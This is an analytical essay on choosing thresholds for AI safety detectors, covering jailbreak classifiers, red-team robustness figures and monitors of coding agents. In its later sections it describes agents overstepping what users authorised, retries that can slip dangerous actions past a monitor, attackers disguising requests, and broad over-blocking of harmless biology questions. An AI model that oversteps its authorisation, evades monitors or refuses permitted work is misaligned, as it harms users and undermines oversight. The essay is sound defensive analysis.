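The best-known case against suspicious detectors comes from computer security. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users. Its machines write a million log records a day. Attackers try to break in twice a day, and each attempt leaves traces in about ten records, so only about 20 of the million records belong to an attack.

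Suppose a detector catches all 20 attack records in a million and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000. It raises about 10 false flags, so two thirds of its flags are right. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it raises about 1,000 false flags, and only 2% of its flags are right. The hit rate makes much less difference. At the lower false-alarm rate, catching 70% of the attack records instead of all of them reduces the share of correct flags only from 67% to 58%.

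Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector's usefulness depends mainly on how well it suppresses false alarms, and that it needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 or lower. Several detectors with published results had rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. A few came close, but Axelsson questioned how well tests on simulated networks would carry over to real ones.

The arithmetic is sound, but the required rate depends on how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson imagined a single security officer, with other duties, who would stop paying attention if half the alarms were false. Studies of power stations and other industrial plants suggested that people would tolerate an even smaller share, but nobody had yet tested this in computer security.

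By that standard, the best threshold in the million-request example fails badly, since more than 99% of its flags are false. If the threshold were raised until half the flags were correct, the detector would catch only about 10 of the 100 harmful requests. The total cost would rise from 35,000 to about 90,000, barely less than the cost of having no detector.

The right answer depends on what happens after a flag. If the detector blocks requests automatically, the ten-thousandth false alarm costs about as much as the first, and the formula works as it stands. If a person has to read every flag, the cost per false alarm is no longer constant, because each one makes the reviewer more likely to miss a real attack. At five minutes each, the flags would take about 980 hours to read, and a reviewer who sees 150 false ones for every real one will probably start dismissing them all. *Intrusion-Detection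 Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. An operator who relies on reviewers should include the lost attention in the cost of a false alarm, which raises the threshold.

### Correcting a score from balanced training data

Developers often train a detector on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, because a representative sample would contain hardly any harmful ones. The detector's scores are then correct for a service where half of all requests are harmful. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the correction, and Elkan proves an equivalent result. In odds, it is:

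corrected odds = odds from the score × (real odds of harm / odds of harm in the training data)

A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. The odds in the training data were 1 to 1, but the real odds are 1 to 9,999, so the corrected odds are 99 to 9,999, a probability of about 1%. Axelsson gets the same 1% for a patient who tests positive for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, when the test is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people.

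A 1% chance of harm is still ten times the 0.1% at which flagging becomes worthwhile, so the detector should flag this request. That 0.1% threshold corresponds to an uncorrected score of 0.91. Applying 0.1% directly to the uncorrected scores would be a mistake, because it would flag about 789,000 of the harmless requests. Leaving the threshold at 0.5, a common default, would produce 66,800 false alarms and 7 misses, for a weighted total of about 73,500.

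The correction assumes that harmful and harmless requests each look the same on the live service as in the training data, and that only their proportions have changed. It also assumes that the scores were accurate probabilities to begin with. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a popular kind of classifier, usually ranks cases in the right order but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and recommends finding its threshold by experiment. Shire and Kim's detector gave very high scores to many harmless prompts that looked dangerous. On a service with many such prompts, a score of 0.99 would mean odds of harm well below 99 to 1.

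Saerens and colleagues also show how to estimate an unknown base rate from the scores themselves. The operator guesses the base rate, corrects every score using that guess, takes the average of the corrected scores as a better guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. They tested this on a neural network trained on two equally common classes. When one class made up 10% of the new cases, the estimate averaged 14.7%. Using the estimate raised the network's accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, almost as high as the 94.0% it reached with the true base rate. But an error of 4.7 percentage points is 470 times as large as a base rate of one in 10,000, so for rare attacks, reading a sample of real traffic is slower but much safer.

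Another method avoids estimating the base rate by choosing the threshold with the lowest worst-case loss across all base rates. In the million-request example, this threshold would wrongly flag about 595,000 requests, because it is set as if about 16% of requests were harmful.

### A cap on false alarms

An operator who can't estimate the costs of errors can instead set a maximum false-alarm rate and catch as many harmful cases as possible within it. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. Setting the threshold this way doesn't require the base rate either, only a good supply of harmless cases, which are easy to collect. The operator can also promise users that the service will wrongly block no more than, say, one harmless request in 1,000, and a surge in attacks won't raise that rate. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) points out that the cost formula offers no such guarantee.

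The threshold needs a margin to keep the false-alarm rate under the 0.1% cap. If it is set so that exactly 10 of 10,000 harmless cases score above it, the true rate will be above 0.1% about 58% of the time, because the threshold partly reflects chance variation in the sample. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) warns that detectors set this way can greatly exceed their caps, and *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (2025) puts the chance of exceeding a cap that holds only on average at around 50%. The ranking of the harmless scores shows how large the margin must be. With 10,000 cases, a threshold that only four of them exceed keeps the true rate below 0.1% with at least 95% confidence.

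A cap on the false alarm rate implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but leaves it unstated. In the million-request example, a cap of 0.1% puts the threshold at 3.09, where the likelihood ratio is 118. By the formula, that threshold is best only if a miss is as bad as 85 false alarms. A cap of 1% is best only if a miss is as bad as about 840. For an operator who thinks a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the 1% cap is therefore close to the best choice and the 0.1% cap is much too strict.

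Under a fixed 0.1% cap, the operator implicitly gives each missed harmful request less weight as such requests become more common. If they became ten times as common, a miss would count as much as 8.5 false alarms, down from 85.

Jacob and colleagues measured their prompt-injection detector at false-alarm rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.05%, and it caught half as many attacks at 0.05% as at 1%. If 100 in a million requests were attacks and a miss were as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the total harm at those settings would equal that of about 15,200, 35,700 and 53,000 false alarms. The strictest cap would give users the fewest false alarms but do more than three times as much total harm as the loosest. This comparison uses the detector's measured rates, so it doesn't need to assume bell curves.

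A cap is still sensible when an operator has made a promise to users or has no defensible estimate of the harm from a miss. The operator should then calculate how much harm from a miss the cap implies and decide whether that figure is believable.

### Attackers who react to the threshold

The threshold can affect p, the base rate that the operator used to calculate it, but the formula treats p as fixed. Attackers are more likely to try when they expect to succeed, and they may go elsewhere if they learn that a monitor is strict.

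Suppose the detector in the million-request example deters most attackers, and harmful requests fall from 100 per million to one per million. The operator updates p, which raises the required likelihood ratio to 1,000, and the detector now misses 79% of harmful requests. Attackers notice and return in greater numbers, sending 1,000 harmful requests in the next million. The detector misses 789 of them, at a cost of 789,000. The best threshold for that many attacks would have cost about 134,000. If the operator updates p again, the detector becomes strict, the attackers leave, and the cycle can start over.

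*Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2003) compared two ways for a firm to set its detector. Decision theory takes the probability of attack as given, as the formula here does, while game theory lets attackers change their behaviour in response to the setting. In the paper's model, firms usually had lower costs with game theory, because the fixed probability often made the detector too strict or too lax. When the two methods gave similar settings, decision theory did as well or better. It is also easier to use, since game theory requires estimates of what each attacker stands to gain or lose, and few firms have those.

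Van Binsbergen and Marx (2007), in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, reply to a later version of this comparison, *Configuration of Detection Software* (2004). They argue that in many settings decision analysis can also handle opponents who react. Both sides accept that somebody has to predict how attackers will respond, and this matters more to an operator than the dispute. The p in the formula should be the share of requests expected to be harmful at the proposed threshold, which may be very different from the share counted last month under another threshold.

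A low count of attacks is weak evidence that a detector is too strict, because its strictness may be deterring attackers. The low count doesn't prove deterrence either, since there may never have been any attackers. If the harm from a few extra misses would be tolerable, the operator can test for deterrence by relaxing the threshold slightly for a random portion of accounts and watching whether harmful requests increase there. The test will underestimate the response if attackers don't discover which accounts have the looser setting.

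Retries also make p unstable, because p counts requests rather than people. An attacker who is blocked and tries nine other wordings turns one harmful request into ten. A stricter detector can therefore raise the base rate even while the number of attackers falls. An operator who lowered the threshold again in response would be reacting partly to retries caused by the detector's own blocks.

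## Setting the threshold of a jailbreak classifier

Anthropic has run its jailbreak classifiers at very different settings. The version it tested in December 2025 would have refused about one request in 2,000. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that intervened in up to one session in 20. It knew that many of the requests caught would be harmless. The two systems covered different topics and guarded models of different strength, so a rate that suits one could be wrong for the other.

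### From two classifiers to a cascade

Anthropic calls its system Constitutional Classifiers. The constitution is a list of rules about forbidden and permitted content, separate from the document that guides Claude's behaviour. The rules concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic uses them to generate artificial training examples.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues described the original version in 2025. Their prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The next version refused 0.38% of production traffic and raised computing costs by 23%, which Cunningham and colleagues still considered an obstacle to wide use.

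That version had one classifier for requests and another for answers. Anthropic then tried a single classifier that reads each answer together with the request that prompted it, which gives the classifier better evidence. This took more compute, so the researchers added a smaller classifier that runs first and clears most of the traffic, and later replaced it with a probe. They rebuilt the 2025 design to compare it with the others.

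| Design | Requests refused per million | High-risk jailbreaks that testers found | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers (2025 design, rebuilt) | 730 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both | 380 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 360 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 28 |
| Probe, then a classifier (January 2026) | 500 | 1 in 198,000 queries | 3.5 |

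Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. Most of that drop did not come from the new design, because their own rebuild of the 2025 design refused only 0.073%. The probe mainly reduced the compute the system needs. It refused slightly more traffic than the two previous designs, but Anthropic measured the designs at different times and on different models, so differences in traffic may explain the gap.

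For the earlier designs, the researchers set thresholds at which a classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. On Anthropic's own traffic, the two designs without a cascade refused 0.073% and 0.038%. A developer who uses a public dataset to cap the rate should therefore check it on live traffic, where it could also be higher.

### A cheap check that refuses nothing

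The January 2026 system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its probe combines the numbers the model computes internally as it writes an answer into a suspicion score, using little more than a weighted sum. The model computes those numbers anyway, so running the probe takes almost no extra computation.

The probe scores every token, which is a word or part of a word, so it has many chances to be wrong about a single answer. The receiver in Alon and colleagues' ultimatum game had the same problem because it repeated its checks every round. If each harmless token had a 1 in 100,000 chance of raising an alarm, independently of the others, a 1,000-token answer would raise a false alarm about 1% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores of 16 neighbouring tokens during training, and use a similar running average when the probe is in use, so that one odd token can't stop an answer.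 Their training method also penalises the probe heavily for assigning a high probability of harm at any point in a harmless exchange.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, which Anthropic made by training Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. A false alarm by the probe only leads to an extra check, while a false alarm by the whole system denies somebody an answer, so the two should have different thresholds. Suppose that a miss is as bad as 1,000 wrongful refusals, and that an extra check is a hundredth as bad as one wrongful refusal. The system should then refuse a request if the chance of harm is above roughly one in 1,000. It should check the request again if the chance is above roughly one in 100,000, provided the second classifier would catch a harmful request. Setting the probe's threshold too high is dangerous because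 the second classifier never checks what the probe lets through.

### How the two scores combine

The second classifier doesn't simply overrule the probe. For an escalated exchange, the system calculates:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × second classifier's score

Both scores are logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of harm. A logit of zero means a 50% chance of harm, and a negative logit means a lower chance.

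Suppose the probe estimates a 90% chance of harm, a logit of 2.2, while the second classifier estimates 1%, a logit of −4.6. The final score is −0.86, equivalent to a 30% chance, so a system that blocked at 50% would let the exchange through. A very confident mistake by the probe is hard to correct. If the probe had estimated 99%, the second classifier's estimate would have had to be below about 0.4% for the exchange to go through.

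The probe's score is still worth keeping, because the two detectors tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tested pairs of detectors on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract weapons information. The probe and the small classifier together let fewer attacks succeed than either did alone, and fewer than two ordinary classifiers together. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same exchanges, which inflates the results, but the pair with the probe did almost as well with equal weights.

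When the researchers set the probe and the ordinary classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat each, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The overall flag rate doesn't show this weakness, which a chemist might notice even though most users would not.

### One million requests

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in shadow deployment on Sonnet 4.5's production traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the complete system would have refused 0.05%.

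Out of a million requests, the probe clears about 945,000 and escalates the other 55,000. Anthropic then uses the combined score to refuse about 500 of the escalated requests and clear the rest. If it had refused every request the probe escalated, it would have refused 110 times as many.

Blocking at the probe would catch any harmful requests that the second classifier wrongly clears. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the extra refusals would be justified only if there were at least about 55 such requests per million. On a service where 100 requests per million are harmful, that is more than half of the harmful requests.

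Some of the 500 refusals are justified, but Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many. If the traffic contained 100 harmful requests per million and the system caught them all, 400 of its 500 refusals would be mistakes. If the traffic contained only five per million, at least 495 of the refusals would be mistakes.

Even 500 mistakes per million requests would be a small burden if they were spread evenly, because someone who sent 20 requests a day would be wrongly refused about four times a year. But the classifier screens for weapons-related science, so its mistakes probably fall mostly on people who work in related fields. If those people sent 1% of all requests and received all the mistaken refusals, the system would wrongly refuse 5% of their requests. The trial also covered only one month, which included the Christmas holidays, when laboratories are probably quieter.

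### What the robustness figure counts

Anthropic reports 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries for the January system, or one per 200,000 queries. This figure is not the classifier's miss rate.

Anthropic offered up to $35,000 to red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They had to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well for detail as one from a model without safeguards, and a strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions. Over an estimated 1,736 hours, red-teamers sent about 198,000 queries and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. Nobody found a strategy that worked on all eight questions.

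This figure is best understood as a measure of how hard it is to find an attack that works broadly. A miss rate would count every harmful answer that got through, but this figure leaves out strategies that worked on five questions or fewer. It also divides by all the queries from active red-teamers, including those that asked for nothing harmful. For weapons, the difficulty of finding a broad attack may matter more than the miss rate, since somebody building one would need many answers.

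One success is too few for a precise comparison. The rebuilt 2025 design had a vulnerability rate nearly four times that of the new system. But if the two were equally hard to break, the new one would still do at least this well by chance about 15% of the time. Anthropic also replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards between the two campaigns. The new system is probably harder to break, but we can't tell from this evidence by how much.

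### A deliberately cautious setting

Anthropic took a much stricter approach with Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. It judged that the model could give attackers help with hacking and biology that they could not find elsewhere, and expected them to try hard to get round the safeguards. The classifiers it described at launch covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor). When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the user saw a notice.

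Anthropic said that less than 5% of sessions were affected. A session usually contains several requests, so this figure can't be compared directly with the January system's rate of 0.05% of requests. If a typical session had ten requests and at most one flag, flagging 5% of sessions would mean flagging 0.5% of requests, ten times the January rate.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the high rate to a "safety margin". The classifiers deliberately block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful, and Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also protects against jailbreaks. An attacker who makes a request look slightly more innocent may get past the classifier but still get nothing dangerous, because the harmful material lies further from the boundary.

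For cybersecurity, Anthropic later published the categories that its classifiers try to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, evading antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
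| Benign use | Debugging, managing patches, analysing logs | Allow, though the safety margin catches some |

An engineer may ask for a working demonstration of a flaw to check that a patch has fixed it. That demonstration is an exploit, so the classifiers should block the request however good the reason.

Anthropic doesn't always count blocking an honest engineer's exploit as an error. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the next version, describes false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Under that definition the block is correct, but it is still a false alarm in the ordinary sense because the request was harmless. A developer could therefore report no false positives even if its classifier blocked every professional who tests systems by attacking them.

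### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

Fable 5's biology classifier was even broader. Anthropic intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The classifier blocked questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, as well as queries from professional researchers. This breadth probably explains many of Fable 5's refusals on biomedical benchmarks.

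Anthropic argues that harmless and harmful biology can be very hard to tell apart. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Before Fable 5, Anthropic blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It was no longer confident this was enough, because well-resourced groups could disguise dangerous projects as ordinary research and the model could now help with more of the work.

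Anthropic also says perfecting the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This is a good argument for a broad block at launch. Biologists who couldn't use Fable 5 in their work were no worse off than if Anthropic had held it back, and everybody else got the model sooner. The argument weakens as the months pass, because Anthropic could have built a more precise classifier in the meantime.

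### Rerouting instead of refusing

A false alarm does less harm if the user still gets a useful answer, which justifies a lower threshold. In the million-request example, a miss is as bad as 1,000 wrongful refusals. If the detector with a d′ of 4 refuses every request it flags, its best threshold produces 5,000 false alarms and 8 misses. If an older model answers the flagged requests instead, and this removes nine tenths of the harm of a refusal without being any use to an attacker, the best threshold produces about 23,000 false alarms and 2 misses. The total harm falls from the equivalent of 12,700 refusals to about 4,600, even though there are more than four times as many false alarms.

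Rerouting helps some users very little. A biologist who wanted Fable 5's new abilities loses most of what they came for, though a programmer may hardly notice the switch. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a flagged conversation stays with the less capable model until the user switches back, and the original message may then trigger the classifier again. The classifiers also check files and search results, so users can set them off without typing anything suspicious.

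Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API have to set up rerouting themselves, and until they do, a flag stops the answer. In September 2026, Anthropic also charged for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers blocked before any answer began, saying that false positives were rarest in those categories. It did not charge for such blocks in cybersecurity, which suggests that false positives were more common there.

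At first, when the AI-development classifier detected requests for help with building frontier language models, Fable 5 gave weakened answers without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and began visibly rerouting these requests to Opus 4.8.

Making the safeguard visible risked more false alarms. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that visible safeguards have to be more robust, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause few false alarms. This is presumably because attackers can learn from a visible block which wordings to avoid. But hiding the safeguard made each false alarm worse, because users could rely on a poor answer without knowing that Anthropic had weakened it. Visible rerouting is the better choice unless it produces far more false alarms.

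### How the settings changed after launch

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government placed export controls on it. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round its safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough to comply, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone until 1 July.

Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so blocking those answers would have prevented very little harm. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. By the formula for the harm of a miss, this was probably a bad trade for the public, but it made sense for Anthropic because the miss had helped take its best model off the market for almost three weeks. Programmers regained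 access to the model, with more false alarms than before.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained it. In the company's tests, the new version rerouted about 85% fewer biology-related requests. If it is right to allow those requests, at most about 15% of the biology requests flagged at launch needed blocking, even if legitimate professional research is counted as needing it. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology.

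An 85% drop could mean that the classifier became better at telling requests apart, or that Anthropic accepted more misses. Anthropic says the new version distinguishes harmless from dual-use questions more accurately, and says it verified that this version would still "generally trigger" on dangerous ones. That suggests the classifier became better at telling requests apart, but without miss rates from before and after the change, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from a looser threshold.

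With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic began allowing users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but it kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users and 85% fewer in biology and medicine. The biology figure probably reflects the August improvement rather than a new one, since Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, according to the system card. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that the company's users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

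Anthropic varies the margin by model. Opus 5 is weaker than Fable 5.1 at hacking, and its safeguards trigger less often. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5's safeguards as the same kind of cascade, in which a probe passes suspicious requests to a second model. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic kept strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards on its November model and expanded the programmes that give vetted organisations access to a less restricted version.

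### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI has also used a cascade, with a simpler first check. Cunningham and colleagues quote its 2025 system card for GPT-5, which describes a fast classifier that checks only whether content is related to biology. Biology-related content then goes to a second check that uses more compute. Anthropic's probe screens for jailbreak attempts from the start, so it can clear an ordinary biology question without a second check.

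A topic filter is probably harder to evade, because an attacker has to hide the subject of a request as well as its purpose. It also escalates every biology student's homework, but it doesn't necessarily escalate more requests overall. If 3% of a service's requests were about biology, an accurate topic filter would escalate 30,000 per million, compared with 55,000 for Anthropic's probe. The students aren't harmed as long as the second check clears them. Fable 5's original biology setting worked roughly like a topic filter without a second check, although the users it caught still got an answer from another model.

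### Strict, middle and loose settings

The table below applies three false-alarm rates to one imaginary detector with a d′ of 4, on a service where 100 in every million requests are harmful. The rates are for blocking at Anthropic's probe (5.5%), the rough estimate for Fable 5 at launch (0.5%) and the January system (0.05%). The misses are calculated from the bell-curve model and are not estimates of how many attacks Anthropic's classifiers let through.

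Attackers can disguise their requests, so the table also shows the misses if disguise lowers every harmful request's score by one standard deviation, which reduces d′ to 3. For each setting, the last column shows how many false alarms would have to be as bad as one miss for that setting to be the best, assuming no disguise. If only one request in a million were harmful, the numbers in that column would be about 100 times as large.

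If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the middle setting does the least total harm of the three, with or without the disguise. The strict setting makes sense when a miss could be catastrophic, or when rerouting means false alarms do little harm. The loose setting suits a service where misuse does limited harm, or where harmful requests are so rare that even a serious risk doesn't justify interrupting more people.

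| Setting | False-alarm rate | False alarms per million requests | Misses per 100 harmful requests | Misses if attackers disguise their requests | Best if one miss is as bad as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5.5% | 55,000 | 1 | 8 | 50,000 false alarms |
| Middle | 0.5% | 5,000 | 8 | 34 | 1,000 false alarms |
| Loose | 0.05% | 500 | 24 | 61 | 57 false alarms |

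## Setting the threshold of an agent monitor

A jailbreak classifier usually judges one exchange at a time, and a false alarm leaves the user without an answer. An agent monitor may judge hundreds of actions in a session, and a false alarm on any of them can interrupt work that has been running for hours. The right verdict also depends on what the user authorised. Deleting a branch of code is routine if the user asked for it, but a serious mistake if the branch belongs to a colleague.

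The best-documented monitor of this kind is auto mode, which allows or blocks actions in Claude Code that the user would otherwise have to approve. Anthropic made it the default for most subscribers in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new terminal sessions now start in auto mode on every plan.

### False alarms add up over a session

If a monitor wrongly blocks a share f of harmless actions and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false block in n harmless actions is:

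1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

In Anthropic's tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, the chance of at least one false block over 100 checked actions is 33% (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰).

| False-alarm rate per checked action | 20 harmless actions | 100 harmless actions | 500 harmless actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1% | 5% | 22% |
| 0.4% | 8% | 33% | 87% |
| 8.5% | 83% | 99.99% | almost 100% |

Some papers count false alarms per action, while *DreamGuard* (2026) counts a whole harmless session as a false alarm if its monitor intervenes at any step. Counting per session gives a much higher figure for the same monitor.

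In practice, false alarms also tend to cluster. A monitor that doesn't recognise a company's own code server will block every attempt to upload code there, so one session may have several false alarms and the next none. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a denial. Some of those denials were presumably correct, so the share of sessions with a false alarm was probably lower.

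A developer can also limit the build-up of false blocks by checking fewer actions. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can do little damage, and its monitor reviews only requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's own use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The monitor reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. Even if all seven denials were mistakes, a session of 100 actions would have only about a 7% chance of a false block.

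OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users who see too many routine reviews to adjust the sandbox first, instead of teaching the monitor to approve them. The drawback is that the monitor never reviews harm the agent does inside the sandbox.

### What auto mode checks

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read and search files without a check by the classifier. It can also edit files inside the project unchecked, because the user can review those edits through version control. The classifier judges nearly everything else, including web requests and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

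Before each of these actions, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something. It also removes the results of earlier actions, because web pages and files can contain prompt injections. The classifier therefore has less evidence than the agent. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or made it up.

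Anthropic tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. When it also read the explanations and results, it did worse on cases where the agent had overstepped. When it read only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

The classifier has more than 20 rules for blocking actions such as destroying data or weakening security. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a user can override most of them by asking for the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. A few rules allow no exceptions, including the one against sending private data to outsiders.

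By default, the classifier trusts only the project's directory and the servers already linked to it, so it treats the rest of a company's systems as external. Anthropic says listing the company's code host and main internal services resolves the most common false alarms. This is better than loosening the threshold because it gives the classifier information it lacked.

### Two stages

Auto mode uses a cascade, like the jailbreak screening described earlier. The first stage immediately answers yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same material, reasons about it step by step and makes the final decision.

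Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, and misses on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

A miss rate of 17% means about nine misses out of 52, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. A classifier might miss a larger share of those. The false-alarm rate is more precise, with an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%, although a few of the 40 blocked actions may have been dangerous.

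Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier had usually recognised the danger but had mistaken something the user said for permission to take the action. A request to clean up a proposed code change, for instance, does not authorise force-pushing. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

The second stage makes the monitor better at telling harmless actions from those it should flag, which raising the threshold alone would not do. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, d′ would be about 2.9 for the first stage and 3.6 for both together. On the same assumption, raising the first stage's threshold until it flagged only 0.4% of harmless actions would have produced a miss rate of about 41%, compared with 17% for the two stages.

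Whether the second stage is worth its extra misses depends on how common dangerous actions are. If 1 in 1,000 checked actions is dangerous, a million checked actions include 1,000 dangerous ones and 999,000 harmless ones.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 84,900 | 66 |
| Both stages | 4,000 | 170 |

If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage prevents about 80,900 false blocks and adds 104 misses, so it is worth using when a miss does less harm than about 780 false blocks. If only 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, that limit would rise to about 7,800. These figures are uncertain because the test included few dangerous cases. If the two stages together actually missed 30% of dangerous actions and the first stage alone still missed 6.6%, the limit at 1 in 1,000 would fall from 780 to about 350.

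### A denial that costs one retry

When auto mode blocks an action, it sends the agent the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to continue. Anthropic says a false alarm therefore usually requires only one retry. Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex recovered by itself from more than half of the denials it received.

False blocks cost less when the agent can find another route, and this can change the best setting. Suppose an average miss costs $1,000. If a false block leaves the agent idle until its user comes back, at a cost of $20, a miss is as bad as 50 false blocks and the second stage is clearly worthwhile. If the agent finds another route for 50 cents, a miss is as bad as 2,000 false blocks and, by the calculation above, the first stage alone would do less harm than both stages together.

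But the first stage's false alarms would soon become disruptive. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user to take over. If the agent is running in an automated process with no user present, Claude Code ends the process. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, an agent doing harmless work would reach 20 denials after about 235 checked actions on average, compared with about 5,000 at a rate of 0.4%.

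The stop is necessary because retries also give a dangerous action more chances to get past the monitor. If each attempt has a 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 43% after three independent attempts and 84% after ten. A single agent's attempts usually resemble each other, so a classifier that catches one will probably catch the next, and the real chances are likely lower. Still, if an agent keeps proposing blocked actions, either it is doing something dangerous or the monitor is blocking safe actions by mistake, and a person should look in both cases.

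Codex stops after three consecutive denials or ten denials in the last 50 reviews. The second condition suits long sessions better than a limit on total denials, because scattered false alarms don't trigger a stop just by accumulating over time.

Users don't always want the agent to try again. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that someone who denies a request may object to the agent's goal, not only its method. Another attempt can then feel like overreach. Both companies tell their agents not to pursue a blocked result by other means, but the agent has to infer what the objection was.

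### Prompts that people stop reading

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked the user to approve each command. This setting is less cautious than it looks, because people who see the same kind of prompt hundreds of times start approving without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity identify it as a core vulnerability.

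Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

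The testers blocked only six commands that auto mode allowed, while auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved. Auto mode alone would have stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands. Also requiring approval from a person who had stopped reading would have raised that only to 943.

Testers also became less careful as the prompts accumulated, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed the same. This is good evidence that too many prompts cause people to miss dangerous commands, so a monitor that sends every doubtful action to a person lowers its own miss rate but raises the person's.

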